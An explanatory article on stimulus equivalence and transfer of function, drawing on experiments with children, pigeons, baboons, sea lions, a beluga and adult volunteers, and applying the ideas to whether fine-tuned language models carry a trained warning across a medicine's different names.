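# Transfer of trained dispositions along derived relations in language models

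## What derived relations and transfer of function are

A derived relation is an untaught link between two items that follows from links a learner has been taught. A child who has learned to match the spoken word "dog" to a certain animal and to the printed word DOG will usually match the printed word to the animal without further teaching. Psychologists have studied derived relations closely since the 1970s. They have also found that when a person learns to respond to one item, such as by pressing a key or feeling afraid, the person often responds the same way to a related item. They call this transfer of function.

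The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to have dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing certain requests, warning about certain products or preferring certain answers. But the training uses particular words, and most things have several names. A model that warns about a drug under its brand name may or may not warn about it under its chemical name.

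Modern research on derived relations in humans began with a reading lesson, which Critchfield, Barnes-Holmes and Dougher (2018) describe in *What Sidman Did*. The student was Kent, a boy with a severe intellectual disability at a state school near Boston. He could already pick out a picture of a cat when he heard "cat", and could say "cat" when he saw the picture. The psychologist Murray Sidman and his team spent more than 15 hours over four weeks teaching him to match 20 spoken words to 20 printed ones. Then, in a single session, Kent matched the printed words to the pictures and the pictures to the printed words. He also began to read the words aloud, although nobody had taught him to do any of these things.

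### The matching task and its three tests

Sidman used the matching-to-sample task. Athabasca University's *Introduction to Stimulus Equivalence* explains it with an imaginary child, Laura, and three sets of word cards, in English (cat, dog, horse), French (chat, chien, cheval) and Spanish (gato, perro, caballo). A teacher lays down one card, the sample, and below it three cards from another set, the comparisons. When the sample is cat, the teacher praises Laura for choosing chat but not for choosing chien or cheval. Once she chooses chat reliably, the link from cat (A) to chat (B) counts as trained. The teacher then trains the link from chat (B) to gato (C) in the same way. Each link has a direction, from the sample to the card Laura must choose.

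The test trials look the same, except that no choice is rewarded. Rewarding the choice of A when B is the sample would teach the link from B to A directly, so the experimenter could no longer call it derived. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* describes the usual way to keep the learner responding, which is to mix the unrewarded trials in with rewarded ones.

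Sidman took his three tests from the mathematical definition of an equivalence relation:

- Reflexivity, A → A. Shown cat, with the English cards as comparisons, Laura picks cat.
- Symmetry, from A → B to B → A. Shown chat, she picks cat, although in training she only ever went the other way.
- Transitivity, from A → B and B → C to A → C. Shown cat, she picks gato, although the two cards have never appeared together.

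Items that pass all three tests form an equivalence class. The tests are separate because a relation can have some of these properties and lack others. "At least as tall as" is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, while "within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Experimenters sometimes save time by running only the C → A test (gato to cat), which a learner should fail without both symmetry and transitivity. Reflexivity is the weakest evidence of the three, since a learner can match identical cards by appearance alone. Schedlowski, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Matching and Stimulus Equivalence Learning Paradigms for Memory Rehabilitation*, note that training learners to match identical items typically produces no new relations, and treat it more as a check on basic discrimination.

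The interest of the whole procedure lies in how much comes free. Take n items. Each can serve as the sample for each of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) directed links. A teacher needs only n − 1 of them to join all the items together. What remains untrained is

n(n − 1) − (n − 1) = (n − 1)².

Training N = n − 1 links among n items leaves N² untrained links between different items, which is 4 for three items and 81 for ten. *The Effect of Baseline Training Structure on Equivalence Class Formation in Children* (Arntzen and Vaidya, 2008) gives the total as N² + N + 1 because it also counts one link from each item to itself, which adds N + 1.

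The formula counts the links that follow logically if the trained relation is sameness. How many of them a given learner produces is an empirical question.

### Relations other than sameness

Sidman's vocabulary does not fit relations other than sameness well. For example, if A is better than B, it follows that B is worse than A, but this derivation is not symmetry. Relational frame theory, an account of human language that the psychologist Steven Hayes and others built partly on Sidman's work, therefore uses broader terms. *Relational Frame Theory and Stimulus Equivalence* (Barnes-Holmes, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues, 2004) presents symmetry as one case of mutual entailment and transitivity as one case of combinatorial entailment. The theory adds a third property, transformation of function, where a "function" is whatever an item makes the learner do or feel.

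In the table, r, s and t stand for relations, and a prime marks the same relation read from the other end.

| Property | General form | With "same" | With "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | A r B gives B r′ A | A same as B gives B same as A | A opposite to B gives B opposite to A |
| Combinatorial entailment | A r B and B s C give A t C and C t′ A | Two "sames" make A same as C | Two "opposites" make A same as C |
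| Transformation of function | A r B, and A has function f, give B the function r(f) | A frightens, so B frightens | A frightens, so B signals safety |

If "same" is +1 and "opposite" is −1, multiplying the values along a path gives the relation between its two ends, so an even number of opposites gives "same" and an odd number gives "opposite". This works because the theory defines opposition narrowly. O'Hora, Roche and colleagues (2002), in *Response Latencies to Multiple Derived Stimulus Relations*, describe opposites as lying equally far from some point on a single dimension, as freezing and boiling do. Looser relations support fewer conclusions. For example, if A is different from B and B is different from C, nothing follows about how A relates to C.

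Experimenters cannot simply use the word "opposite" when testing that relation, so O'Hora and colleagues first trained volunteers to use arbitrary strings of characters, such as a row of question marks, as cues. When the sample was a short line, the correct choice was the long line if the cue meant "opposite" and the short line if it meant "same". After enough training, volunteers could use the cues to tell which relation to apply to nonsense syllables such as CUG and ZID, which have no length to compare. In a similar earlier experiment by Steele and Hayes (1991), which O'Hora and colleagues summarise, volunteers learned that two items were each the opposite of a third and then, without being taught to, treated the two as the same. They took longer to derive an answer from two "opposite" relations than from two "same" relations.

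Transfer of function is the simple case, where the relation is sameness and the response carries over unchanged. Even then, some responses don't transfer. For example, the word "lemon" can make a person's mouth water, but it doesn't lead them to try to squeeze the word. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science therefore distinguishes two kinds of contextual cue. One controls which relation a person derives, and the other controls which functions change as a result.

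Researchers still dispute why people derive relations. Regaço, Harte and colleagues (2025), in *Naming, Stimulus Equivalence and Relational Frame Theory*, describe three explanations. Sidman held that equivalence results directly from the arrangement of rewards. Relational frame theorists regard it as a skill people learn from many examples of relating things. Naming theorists trace it to how children learn to name things and respond to names. The definitions only specify which responses must appear in which test, so they do not depend on which explanation is right, and a researcher can apply them to a language model without first settling what happens inside it.

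### Training a model, and prompting it

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using either a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, often questions paired with the answers the developer wants, or a reward signal instead of fixed text. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

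A fact can influence a model's answer from the weights or from the context. A fact learned in training is in weights and can affect any conversation, while a fact the user puts in the prompt is in context and is available only as long as the prompt is. The difference matters a great deal for derived relations. When the prompt contains the sentence "A is B", the model can use both names, whichever one the question mentions. When the fact is only in the weights, the model has to recall it from a question that may contain only one of the names. A model that has only seen the sentence with A first has practiced predicting B from A, but not A from B.

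Researchers call the hard version of the task out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion from facts it learned in training, with neither the facts nor the intermediate steps written out.

### A medicine with three names

A fictional medicine has the brand name Brelvane (A), the chemical name ostrimidol (B), and the pharmacy stock code KT-4471 (C). A developer fine-tunes a model on many sentences that identify Brelvane as ostrimidol, and many others that identify ostrimidol as KT-4471, always with the names in that order. The developer then trains the model to answer any question about taking Brelvane with a warning not to drink alcohol. If a user asks whether it is all right to take KT-4471 this evening, will the model warn about alcohol?

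It should, since the tablets are the same tablets. But consider the steps. Training built these links:

Brelvane → ostrimidol → KT-4471, and Brelvane → warning.

The user asks about KT-4471, but the warning is attached to Brelvane. To get from one to the other, the model has to go from KT-4471 back to ostrimidol and from ostrimidol back to Brelvane, both against the direction of training, and then forward from Brelvane to the warning. Researchers have found that models are often bad at even one such reversal, a failure known as the reversal curse.

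Now suppose the developer attaches the warning to KT-4471 instead, and the user asks about Brelvane. The path is

Brelvane → ostrimidol → KT-4471 → warning,

and every step runs the way training ran. The facts are the same in both versions and so is the conclusion. The demands on the model are not. A model that can combine links but cannot reverse them would pass this version and fail the other. An experimenter who ran only the failing version might conclude that dispositions do not spread between names, when the trouble lay in getting from one name to the other. It helps to test both directions, and also to ask the model outright which brand KT-4471 is.

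Counting reversals assumes that the model links the names when the user asks a question. But while the model trains on questions about Brelvane, the name may already call up ostrimidol and KT-4471 internally, by forward steps, and the update that attaches the warning to Brelvane may also attach it partly to them. The model would then warn about KT-4471 without reversing anything when asked. Only experiments can show whether training does this.

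A model can also, in principle, pass a matching-to-sample test of symmetry without reversing the trained relation, because the test lists the possible answers. Asked whether KT-4471 is Brelvane or some other product, the model could start from each brand in turn, follow the relation in the trained direction, and choose the brand that leads to KT-4471. An open question gives it no list of brands to try. A correct choice from a list is therefore weaker evidence of symmetry than a correct answer to an open question.

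Not every response should carry over. The alcohol warning is about the substance, so it should apply under all of the medicine's names. But if the developer had trained the model to say that Brelvane comes in a blue box, that would be a fact about the brand, and the model would be wrong to say it of ostrimidol in general.

### Chains, hubs and the number of reversals

The medicine's names form a chain, one of three standard layouts that Arntzen and Vaidya describe. In a one-to-many layout, one item leads to all the others. In an example from memory rehabilitation given by Schedlowski and colleagues, a patient learns to go from the written name "Anna" to a photograph, and from "Anna" to the word "daughter". The therapist then checks whether the patient connects the photograph with "daughter". In a many-to-one layout, several items lead to the same one, as when a reference book lists a dozen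 brand names and gives the same chemical name after each.

With three items, every layout trains two of the six directed links and leaves four to be derived. The layout determines which four are left and how many reversals each one needs.

| Layout | Trained | Untrained, with reversals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B, B → C | A → C (0), B → A (1), C → B (1), C → A (2) |
| One to many | A → B, A → C | B → A (1), C → A (1), B → C (1), C → B (1) |
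| Many to one | B → A, C → A | A → B (1), A → C (1), B → C (1), C → B (1) |

Only the chain has a derived link that a learner can reach by following trained links in the direction they were trained. The gap widens with size. In a chain of ten items, 36 of the 81 untrained links can be reached this way, compared with none in a ten-item hub of either kind. The same learner, if it could combine links but never reverse them, would score 36 out of 81 on the chain and zero on the hubs.

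Where a developer attaches a trained response affects how related items connect to it. If a dozen brand names all lead to one chemical name and the warning is attached to the chemical name, every brand is two forward steps from the warning. If the warning is attached to one of the brands instead, the other eleven connect to it by going forward to the chemical name and then backward to that brand. The central item is a less favourable place for the warning in a one-to-many layout, where the links run from the central item to the others, because every other item needs a backward step to reach it.

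Experiments often mix layouts. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* describes a 1982 study in which Sidman and Tailby taught children A → B, A → C and D → C, using Greek letters and their spoken names. To get from B to D, a child has to reverse A → B, follow A → C, and then reverse D → C.

The layout of training seems to matter for people too, though the evidence is mixed. Arntzen and Vaidya trained four children on sets of three items, and three of the four formed equivalence classes after many-to-one training but not after one-to-many. All the children did the one-to-many condition first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice, as Arntzen and Vaidya acknowledge. Among studies of adults, some found better results with many-to-one training, some with one-to-many, and some found no difference.

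### Relation or resemblance

A response can also spread in a much more ordinary way, when the new item resembles the old one. A dog that has learned to come to one whistle will come to a slightly different whistle. This is generalization by resemblance, and it does not involve a derived relation.

Critchfield and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a forgotten reaction-time experiment that Rexroad published in 1926. A man who had learned to move his middle finger whenever a light flashed green also moved it when the printed word "green" appeared. Resemblance would have explained the same response to a bluish-green light, but a coloured light and a row of black letters have no physical feature in common, so something other than appearance connected them. Laboratories use nonsense syllables and unfamiliar shapes largely to rule out resemblance and the influence of what volunteers already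 know. Laura's cards would be unsuitable because "chat" contains every letter of "cat".

The problem is worse with language models because resemblance has many forms. Two names can share tokens, and two items can belong to the same category or appear in questions with the same wording. A model trained on several hundred warnings about drinking alcohol with Brelvane may start giving the warning for every medicine, or for anything a person might take in the evening. If it does, it will also give the warning for KT-4471, and the result will look exactly like transfer along the chain of names.

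The way to tell them apart is a control item that is just as similar but has no link to the trained one. Invent a second medicine, with its own brand name, chemical name and stock code, and train the model on those names in the same way and the same amount, but never train a warning for any of them. Then compare the two stock codes:

transfer = P(warning | code of the medicine with the trained warning) − P(warning | code of the control medicine).

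Suppose the model warns about KT-4471 in 80% of trials. If it warns about the control code in only 5%, the tendency to warn has very probably transferred through the links between the names. If the control figure is 78%, the model has mostly learned to warn about medicines in general, and the two-point difference may be noise.

Swapping the roles of the two medicines in a second run guards against the chance that one code sounds more like a sedative. O'Hora and colleagues similarly assigned their syllables to roles at random for each volunteer. Another useful check is to train a separate copy of the model on the same warnings, but with the stock codes shuffled among the medicines. If that copy warns about KT-4471 just as often, the original model's warnings did not depend on the link between the names.

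## Which learners derive untrained relations, and after what training

People usually pass a symmetry test without being taught the reversed links, and most other animals fail it. In 1982, Sidman's team taught children, rhesus monkeys and baboons to match one set of items to another, then swapped the samples with the comparisons. Four of the six children, who were about five years old, chose correctly on the swapped trials. The three monkeys and two baboons did no better than chance, as Urcuioli (2015) recounts in *A successful search for symmetry (and other derived relations)*.

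Most later experiments on animals also failed to find clear evidence of symmetry. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* tallies 40 animal studies from two reviews. Sixteen produced no evidence of symmetry, and only seven gave clearly positive results with no obvious alternative explanation. Five of the seven used pigeons and two used sea lions, so success does not seem to depend on how closely related the animal is to humans. In all seven, the experimenters trained something besides the basic A → B pairs.

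### What counts as an item for a pigeon

Pigeons are usually tested with three keys in a row, with the sample on the centre key and the comparisons on the two side keys. A pigeon that has learned to peck a triangle after seeing red then takes a symmetry test with the triangle in the centre and red at the side, both in new positions. The move may affect the pigeon's choice, though it would not affect a person's. In a 1998 experiment that Urcuioli describes, pigeons learned to match line patterns to identical line patterns, with the sample always in the centre. When the experimenters moved the sample to a side key, accuracy fell nearly to chance, although the correct answer was the same.

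If "red in the centre" and "red at the side" are different items to a pigeon, the usual test presents two new items instead of reversing the trained link. Sidman's team raised this possibility in 1982. It can be addressed by showing each sample on the left key half the time and on the right key the other half during training. Pigeons trained this way scored about 80% when a sample appeared in the centre, against 93% in the familiar positions. But location was not the whole problem, because 12 pigeons trained with this precaution still chose the symmetrical answer only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

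The remaining difference was order, since the sample always comes before the comparison. Pigeons may also treat "red, seen first" and "red, seen second" as different items.

### Frank and Wasserman's three experiments

Frank and Wasserman (2005), in *Associative Symmetry in the Pigeon After Successive Matching‐to‐Sample Training*, used a task that removes differences in location by showing every picture in the same place, one at a time. The pigeon sees a sample and then a single comparison. Pecking the comparison brings food for some pairs but not for others. A bird that has learned the pairs pecks the comparison quickly when food is due and slowly when it is not.

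In the first experiment, they mixed the A → B trials with identity trials (A → A and B → B), in which food was available only if the second picture was the same as the first. Each picture therefore appeared sometimes first and sometimes second. When Frank and Wasserman then tested B → A, the two pigeons responded as selectively as they did in the trained direction. In the second experiment, other pigeons had only the A → B trials, and they showed no symmetry. In the third, a further group began with only A → B trials and also failed. Frank and Wasserman then retrained them with identity trials mixed in, and some symmetry appeared, though less than in the first experiment. They suggested that pigeons may have to learn identity matching alongside the other pairs from the start. (Researchers have since tried adding "A is A" statements to the training of language models.)

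Each experiment used only a few birds, so replication matters. Urcuioli found symmetry in 2008 using colours and shapes instead of pictures, and he and a colleague found it again in 2015. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) cites both as successful replications, along with two contrary results in rats, from 2015 and 2022. FORRT's *Associative Symmetry, Antisymmetry, and a Theory of Pigeons' Equivalence‐Class Formation*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the 2015 rat experiment as a failed replication. Those rats came to match identical odours without specific training, but did not reverse the odour pairs they had been trained on. Identity training also does little to produce symmetry in pigeons on the ordinary task with two comparisons. So the finding is real for pigeons in one kind of task, but nobody has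 shown that it holds much more widely.

It is also unclear why identity training should help. Frank found no symmetry in 2007 after training A → B, C → A and B → D, so getting the bird used to seeing A and B in both positions does not seem to be enough. Frank also found none after training A → B with C → C and D → D, so practice at identity matching with other items does not seem to be enough either.

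### Urcuioli's theory

Urcuioli's explanation treats an item as a combination of what it is and when it appears. R1 is red as a sample and R2 is red as a comparison, while T1 and T2 are the triangle in the same two roles. The explanation relies mainly on two of the theory's rules. The two members of a pair that regularly earns food form a class, and two classes that share a member merge.

Training red → triangle creates the class {R1, T2}. The symmetry test shows the triangle first and red second, which makes it a question about T1 and R2. Neither is in the class, so the pigeon has no basis for an answer. Identity training adds {R1, R2} and {T1, T2}. The first of these shares R1 with the original class and the second shares T2, so all three merge:

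{R1, T2} + {R1, R2} + {T1, T2} → {R1, R2, T1, T2}.

Now T1 and R2 belong together, and the pigeon pecks red after a triangle. The rules also explain Frank's failures, because training A → B, C → A and B → D gives the classes {A1, B2}, {C1, A2} and {B1, D2}, no two of which share a member.

The theory also makes a surprising prediction for pigeons given identity training with the shapes but oddity training with the colours, so that pecking green after red earns food, as does pecking red after green. The class {R1, G2} replaces {R1, R2}, and merging now puts T1 with G2. After learning red → triangle, the pigeon should respond to a triangle by pecking green rather than red. Urcuioli found this and called it antisymmetry, and FORRT records a successful replication.

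Two oddity tasks together should restore ordinary symmetry. Campos, Urcuioli and Swisher (2014) tested this with five pigeons and five controls in *Concurrent Identity Training is not Necessary for Associative Symmetry in Successive Matching*.

| Trained alongside colour → shape | Prediction for shape → colour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for colours and shapes | Symmetry | Symmetry |
| Identity for one, oddity for the other | Antisymmetry | Antisymmetry |
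| Oddity for both | Symmetry | Symmetry in four of five pigeons |
| Oddity for colours, plus shape → two new colours | Neither | Neither |

When Campos and colleagues later changed one of the two oddity tasks to identity, three of the five birds switched to antisymmetry. This follows the same arithmetic as "same" and "opposite". With only two colours and two shapes, identity acts as +1 and oddity as −1, and the product of the two tasks is +1 for symmetry and −1 for antisymmetry. Identity training is therefore one way to connect an item's two roles, but it isn't necessary.

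Contrary to the theory's prediction, two of four pigeons trained on A → B, B → A and C → C went on to match A to A, perhaps because they had learned a general habit of matching identical things. To explain why pigeons still mostly fail in the two-choice task, Urcuioli adds the assumption that classes form more easily when unrewarded pairs keep appearing among the rewarded ones. In the one-at-a-time task, half the trials end without food however well the bird has learned, whereas in the two-choice task a bird that knows the right answers seldom meets an unrewarded pair.

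Its account of transitivity is more surprising than its account of symmetry. Deriving A → C from A → B and B → C requires no reversal, yet the account predicts that pigeons trained only on those two pairs will fail to derive it. B comes second in the first pair and first in the second, so a pigeon should treat it as two different items, B2 and B1, which breaks the chain. Urcuioli reports that two pigeons trained on A → B and B → C alone showed no transitivity, while two that also learned B → B did.

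Animals do much better on a different task that also goes by the name of transitivity. The experimenter rewards A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offers B and D together for the first time. Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons all tend to choose B. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a model that produces this result without any reasoning about order. Faced with B and D, the animal treats the pair as B and C a third of the time (and picks B), as C and D a third of the time (and avoids D), and guesses on the rest. It then picks B with probability

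(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 ≈ 83%,

which is close to what many animals score. A correct answer to an untrained question does not establish that the learner combined two relations.

### Sea lions, a beluga whale and baboons

The sea lion result came from a great deal of training. Schusterman and Kastak (1993) taught one sea lion A → B for 30 sets of three items, then tested B → A on 12 of the sets, six at a time. To pass a set, the animal had to get the first trial right and make at most one error overall. It passed three of the first six. The experimenters then taught it the reversed pairs it had failed, and it passed five of the next six. After it had learned B → C, it passed the C → B test on 10 of 12 sets. The animal seems to have improved at reversing links in general, and Schusterman attributed its success to this experience.

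Murayama, Suzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale*, taught Nack, a 28-year-old beluga at an aquarium in Japan, to touch a particular symbol when he saw each of four objects: a swimming fin, a mask, a bucket and a boot. He had already passed symmetry tests with the fin and the mask. With the bucket and the boot, which were new, he went from symbol to object correctly in 80% and 83% of unrewarded trials, where guessing would give 50%. He also knew a sound for each object. When he heard a sound, he chose the right symbol between 80% and 100% of the time, depending on the object, which takes two forward steps, from sound to object and from object to symbol. Later he made the right call when he saw a symbol, which he had never done before. This means going backward from symbol to object and then forward to the call. The performance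 is impressive, but it comes from one whale who had taken part in several earlier cognitive experiments.

The best evidence of symmetry after one-way training alone comes from baboons. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, twenty baboons each learned two pairs of shapes on a touchscreen. The experimenters then swapped the samples and comparisons and rewarded the animals for learning the new task. In one condition the correct answers kept the old pairs together (B1 → A1, B2 → A2), and in the other they crossed them (B1 → A2, B2 → A1). Every baboon did both conditions, with different shapes. The baboons needed an average of 42 blocks of trials to learn the matching pairs and 77 to learn the crossed ones. The two conditions should have been equally hard if the original training had left no trace of the reverse links.

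The effect was small at the start of the test, with 54% correct for matching pairs and 46% for crossed ones. For the pair each baboon had learned better, the scores were 66% and 33%, and 17 of the 20 animals got the first trial of the matching version right, before any feedback. Sidman's team had tested two baboons and could easily have missed an effect this small. The baboons also did much worse than in the trained direction, where they had scored at least 80%. The experimenters suggest that an animal may store both a directional link, which records what came first, and a non-directional one, which records only that two things go together. A baboon might have the second kind of link and still have trouble using it.

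### People, without the usual help

The evidence on humans has had less scrutiny than the evidence on animals. The two researchers who ran the baboon experiment also reviewed 37 human studies and found problems in nearly all of them. In most of the studies, the sample stayed on the screen with the comparisons, so people saw both items together and could learn the link in either direction. In many, the wording of the instructions suggested that the links ran both ways.

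Navarro and Wasserman designed a task to avoid this, using pictures of hard-to-name objects and complex colour patterns. In their one-way networks, if object 5 led to pattern 5, then pattern 5 led to a different object, such as object 8. Someone who had learned only the trained links would find this arrangement no harder than any other. Someone who had also derived the link from pattern 5 back to object 5 would be tempted to choose object 5 when it was a wrong answer, so those mistakes would be evidence of symmetry.

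Twenty people who learned only one-way networks were less accurate when the tempting wrong answer was on the screen (54%) than when it was not (71%), and 19 of the 20 showed this difference. In a second experiment, the sample disappeared one second before the choices appeared. Accuracy was 58% with the tempting answer on the screen and 75% without it, and 18 of 20 people showed the difference. Four pigeons had shown no such effect in an earlier version of the task. People seem to form the backward link even when it makes them less accurate.

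### Two signals with one answer

Pigeons fairly readily show what Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, calls acquired equivalence, which looks at least as demanding as symmetry. A pigeon learns to peck a large circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after either a green light or a horizontal line. It then learns to peck blue after the red light and white after the green light, with no new training on the lines. When the vertical line appears with a choice of blue and white, the pigeon tends to peck blue, although it was never trained to do so after that line. The new response transfers from the red light to the vertical line because the pigeon had learned to peck the large circle after both.

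The vertical line leads to the large circle, but getting from the circle to red would take a backward step, which pigeons are bad at. Urcuioli's rules suggest that they may not need this step, because the large circle appears second in both pairs and so counts as the same item in each, which lets the two classes merge through it. Another possibility is that red already reminds the pigeon of the large circle while it is learning to peck blue, so blue becomes partly associated with the circle. The vertical line would then lead to the circle and on to blue, using only forward steps. Either way, a learner can fail a symmetry test and still transfer a new response from one item to another. Acquired equivalence is also a simple form of transfer of function, which in people extends to reactions such as fear.

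### Why people derive relations

Sidman thought that equivalence was a basic result of reinforcement (reward for correct responses), needing neither language nor special practice. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with pigeons, which have no language. Their performance on untrained pairs changed from symmetry to antisymmetry when the experimenters changed which pairs earned food. However, many animals learn the trained pairs for reward and then fail the tests. Sidman's answer was that experimenters may have misjudged what the animal treats as an item, and for pigeons he was largely right. But any failure could be explained this way, and Colombo and Scarf quote the psychologist Euan Macphail's admission that nobody can list all the features of a test that might put an animal at a disadvantage. Urcuioli's version of the idea does more than excuse failures, because it predicted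 antisymmetry. It does not yet explain why people, unlike pigeons, treat red as the same item wherever and whenever it appears.

Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe argue that equivalence depends on naming. On their account, a person who calls two things by one name responds to both as things with that name, which puts them in a class. Without naming, there should be no equivalence. The theory fits the broad contrast between children and other animals, and it fits Kent, who could already name the pictures before he learned to read. Nack is weak evidence against it, since he had a call for each object and picked out the object when he heard the call, which is close to naming. But if pigeons can show symmetry, naming is not necessary for it. Navarro and Wasserman's experiments with hard-to-name pictures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because people can make up private labels for almost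 anything. Naming may well help people without being the source of the ability.

Relational frame theorists hold that people learn to derive relations from many examples. A child hears "this is a ball" while looking at one, is later asked "where's the ball?", and after enough reversals of this kind starts to reverse new links unprompted. The records of the sea lion and one chimpanzee look like small-scale versions of this process. Colombo and Scarf report that the chimpanzee showed no symmetry at first but did after training on six sets of items, although it returned to chance with new items. But Lana, a chimpanzee with years of practice at using symbols for objects, scored around chance on reversed pairs across repeated sessions. Practice with many examples also cannot be strictly necessary, since neither Frank and Wasserman's pigeons nor the baboons earned food for a reversed pair before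 their tests.

That leaves the theory as a claim about where the human ability comes from, which is very hard to test. Every adult volunteer has had years of such examples before entering the laboratory, so an experiment that leaves out backward training can't rule out its influence, and nobody can raise a child without it. Researchers can at least choose what goes into a language model's training text.

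## How fear, avoidance and liking spread to related items in people

People can come to fear an item through a derived relation, even if nothing bad has ever happened in its presence. *Safe From Harm* (Dymond, Schlund and colleagues, 2012) compared fear derived in this way with fear learned directly and fear learned from an instruction.

### The "Safe From Harm" experiment

Dymond and colleagues divided 90 people at Swansea University at random into three groups. Everyone first chose a level of electric shock that felt uncomfortable but not painful. The colours changed roles from person to person, but for someone in the derived group the experiment might have run as follows:

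1. The person learned to match two nonsense words to coloured circles: Zid → blue, Zid → green, Vek → yellow and Vek → red. This took 74 trials on average.
2. In a test without feedback, the person had to match blue with green and yellow with red, in both directions, 16 times in a row.
3. Blue and yellow appeared six times each. A shock followed blue every time and never followed yellow.
4. The person discovered that pressing a certain key while blue was on the screen cancelled the shock, and went on until they pressed it on at least five of six blue trials.
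5. Blue, yellow and green appeared six times each, with no shocks. The person had not seen green since the matching task.

The other two groups skipped the matching task. The learned group saw only two circles throughout. The instructed group also saw a third circle, and the experimenters told them in advance which key to press when it appeared.

People in the derived group pressed the key on about 70% of green trials. About 70% of them pressed the first time green appeared, before they had seen what followed it. However, they pressed less often for green than the instructed group did for its third circle. They also thought that, if they didn't press the key, a shock was less likely after green than after blue.

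Dymond and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the three routes produce equal avoidance. The difference between blue and green in the derived group was not statistically significant (p = 0.158), but with 30 people a real difference could easily go undetected. The comparison with the instructed group is also uneven, because the analysis included only the instructed participants who had obeyed the instruction on every trial of the avoidance stage.

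A bigger problem is that the final test did not include a new circle or the red one, which belonged with the safe yellow one. Pressing the key had no penalty, so a cautious person might have pressed it for any circle they were unsure about. Dymond and several of the same colleagues had run a better-controlled experiment in 2011. People learned two classes of four abstract items, then learned to press a key to avoid unpleasant pictures and sounds that followed one member of the first class. Nothing unpleasant followed the second class. When tested on the untrained items, everyone pressed the key for those in the first class and nobody did for those in the second. This is good evidence that the avoidance spread along the learned links.

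### Fear and its extinction

Dougher, Augustson and colleagues (1994) first demonstrated the spread of fear itself in *The transfer of respondent eliciting and extinction functions through stimulus equivalence classes*. They taught eight people two classes of four items and then gave them a shock after one member of one class. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, as they do when alarmed. In six of the eight, it also rose for the other members of that class.

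Fear usually fades if the feared item keeps appearing and nothing bad happens, which psychologists call extinction. In their second experiment, Dougher and colleagues gave eight more people shocks after each of the four members of a class, then repeatedly showed them one member without a shock. Afterward, the other three members no longer raised skin conductance in any of the eight people. When the experimenters resumed the shocks for that one member, the response to the others returned as well.

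In *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with more people and proper statistical tests. Of 51 students, 35 learned two classes of four abstract figures within the 30 minutes allowed. Training linked A to each of B, C and D. A shock then followed B on eight of its ten appearances. Afterwards the students also expected a shock after the other members of B's class, and their skin conductance rose when those figures appeared.

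Vervoort and colleagues then split the students into two groups. One group saw B 15 times without a shock, and their fear of the other members fell along with their fear of B. The other group saw C 15 times without a shock but stayed afraid of B. This makes sense if people were reasoning about what they had seen. When shocks no longer follow B, the obvious conclusion is that the shocks are over. But B may still be dangerous after C appears without a shock, because C had never been followed by one.

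The evidence on this point conflicts. Roche, Kanter and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of "Direct" Versus "Derived" Extinction of Avoidance Responding*, taught 20 people to press a key to avoid gruesome photographs, then showed some of them the original signals without the photographs and the others only related items. In both groups, most people also stopped avoiding the items they had not seen during extinction. Roche and colleagues measured avoidance of pictures, whereas Vervoort and colleagues measured fear of a shock, and either the response measured or the unpleasant event used might explain the different results.

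The question matters for treating phobias because a therapist often cannot recreate the event that started the fear and has to work with something related to it. It also matters for the medicine with three names. If a developer trains a model to stop giving the alcohol warning for KT-4471, the model may or may not stop giving it for Brelvane, even if the warning itself had spread from one name to the other.

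### When the relation changes the response

In all of these fear experiments, the relation was sameness. If the relation is "more than", the theory predicts that people will fear the related item more than the one paired with the shock. *Transformation of the discriminative and eliciting functions of generalized relational stimuli* (Dougher, Hamilton and colleagues, 2007) tested this with three abstract symbols, A, B and C. Students learned to choose the smallest of three pictures when they saw A, the middle one when they saw B, and the largest when they saw C. The experimenters then paired B with a mild shock. In six of eight people, skin conductance rose less for A than for B, and more for C than for B, although no shock had followed C.

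This result may not have required a derived relation. Munnelly, Stewart and Dymond (2019), in *Symbolic Generalization of Discriminative Functions*, point out that the training tied C directly to large pictures. C may have come to mean "large", and a large version of something alarming is more alarming. Dougher and colleagues did run a further experiment with coloured circles of equal size, but it measured key pressing, not fear. People learned to rank the circles as if they differed in size, and five of six then pressed a key faster for the "larger" circle than for the one they had practised with, and slower for the "smaller" one.

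Munnelly and colleagues tried to reproduce the key-pressing result with a stricter method. They first taught people two symbols meaning "more than" and "less than", using pictures of different numbers of objects. They then used the symbols to teach an order among five abstract images, A < B < C < D < E. People practised pressing the space bar about once a second for C, and then saw all five images. If the response followed the relation, they should have pressed more slowly for A and B than for C, and faster for D and E.

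Only seven of 17 people did this on at least two of their three rounds. The predicted pattern appeared in 19 of the 51 rounds. Munnelly and colleagues calculate that guessing would produce it with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or in about three rounds of 51. Their calculation wrongly treats rounds from the same person as independent, but the pattern was still far too common to be luck. In a second experiment, with the images in a fixed order and only one round, none of four people showed it. When four others repeated the practice and the test, three did. Eight people who had learned no order never showed it consistently.

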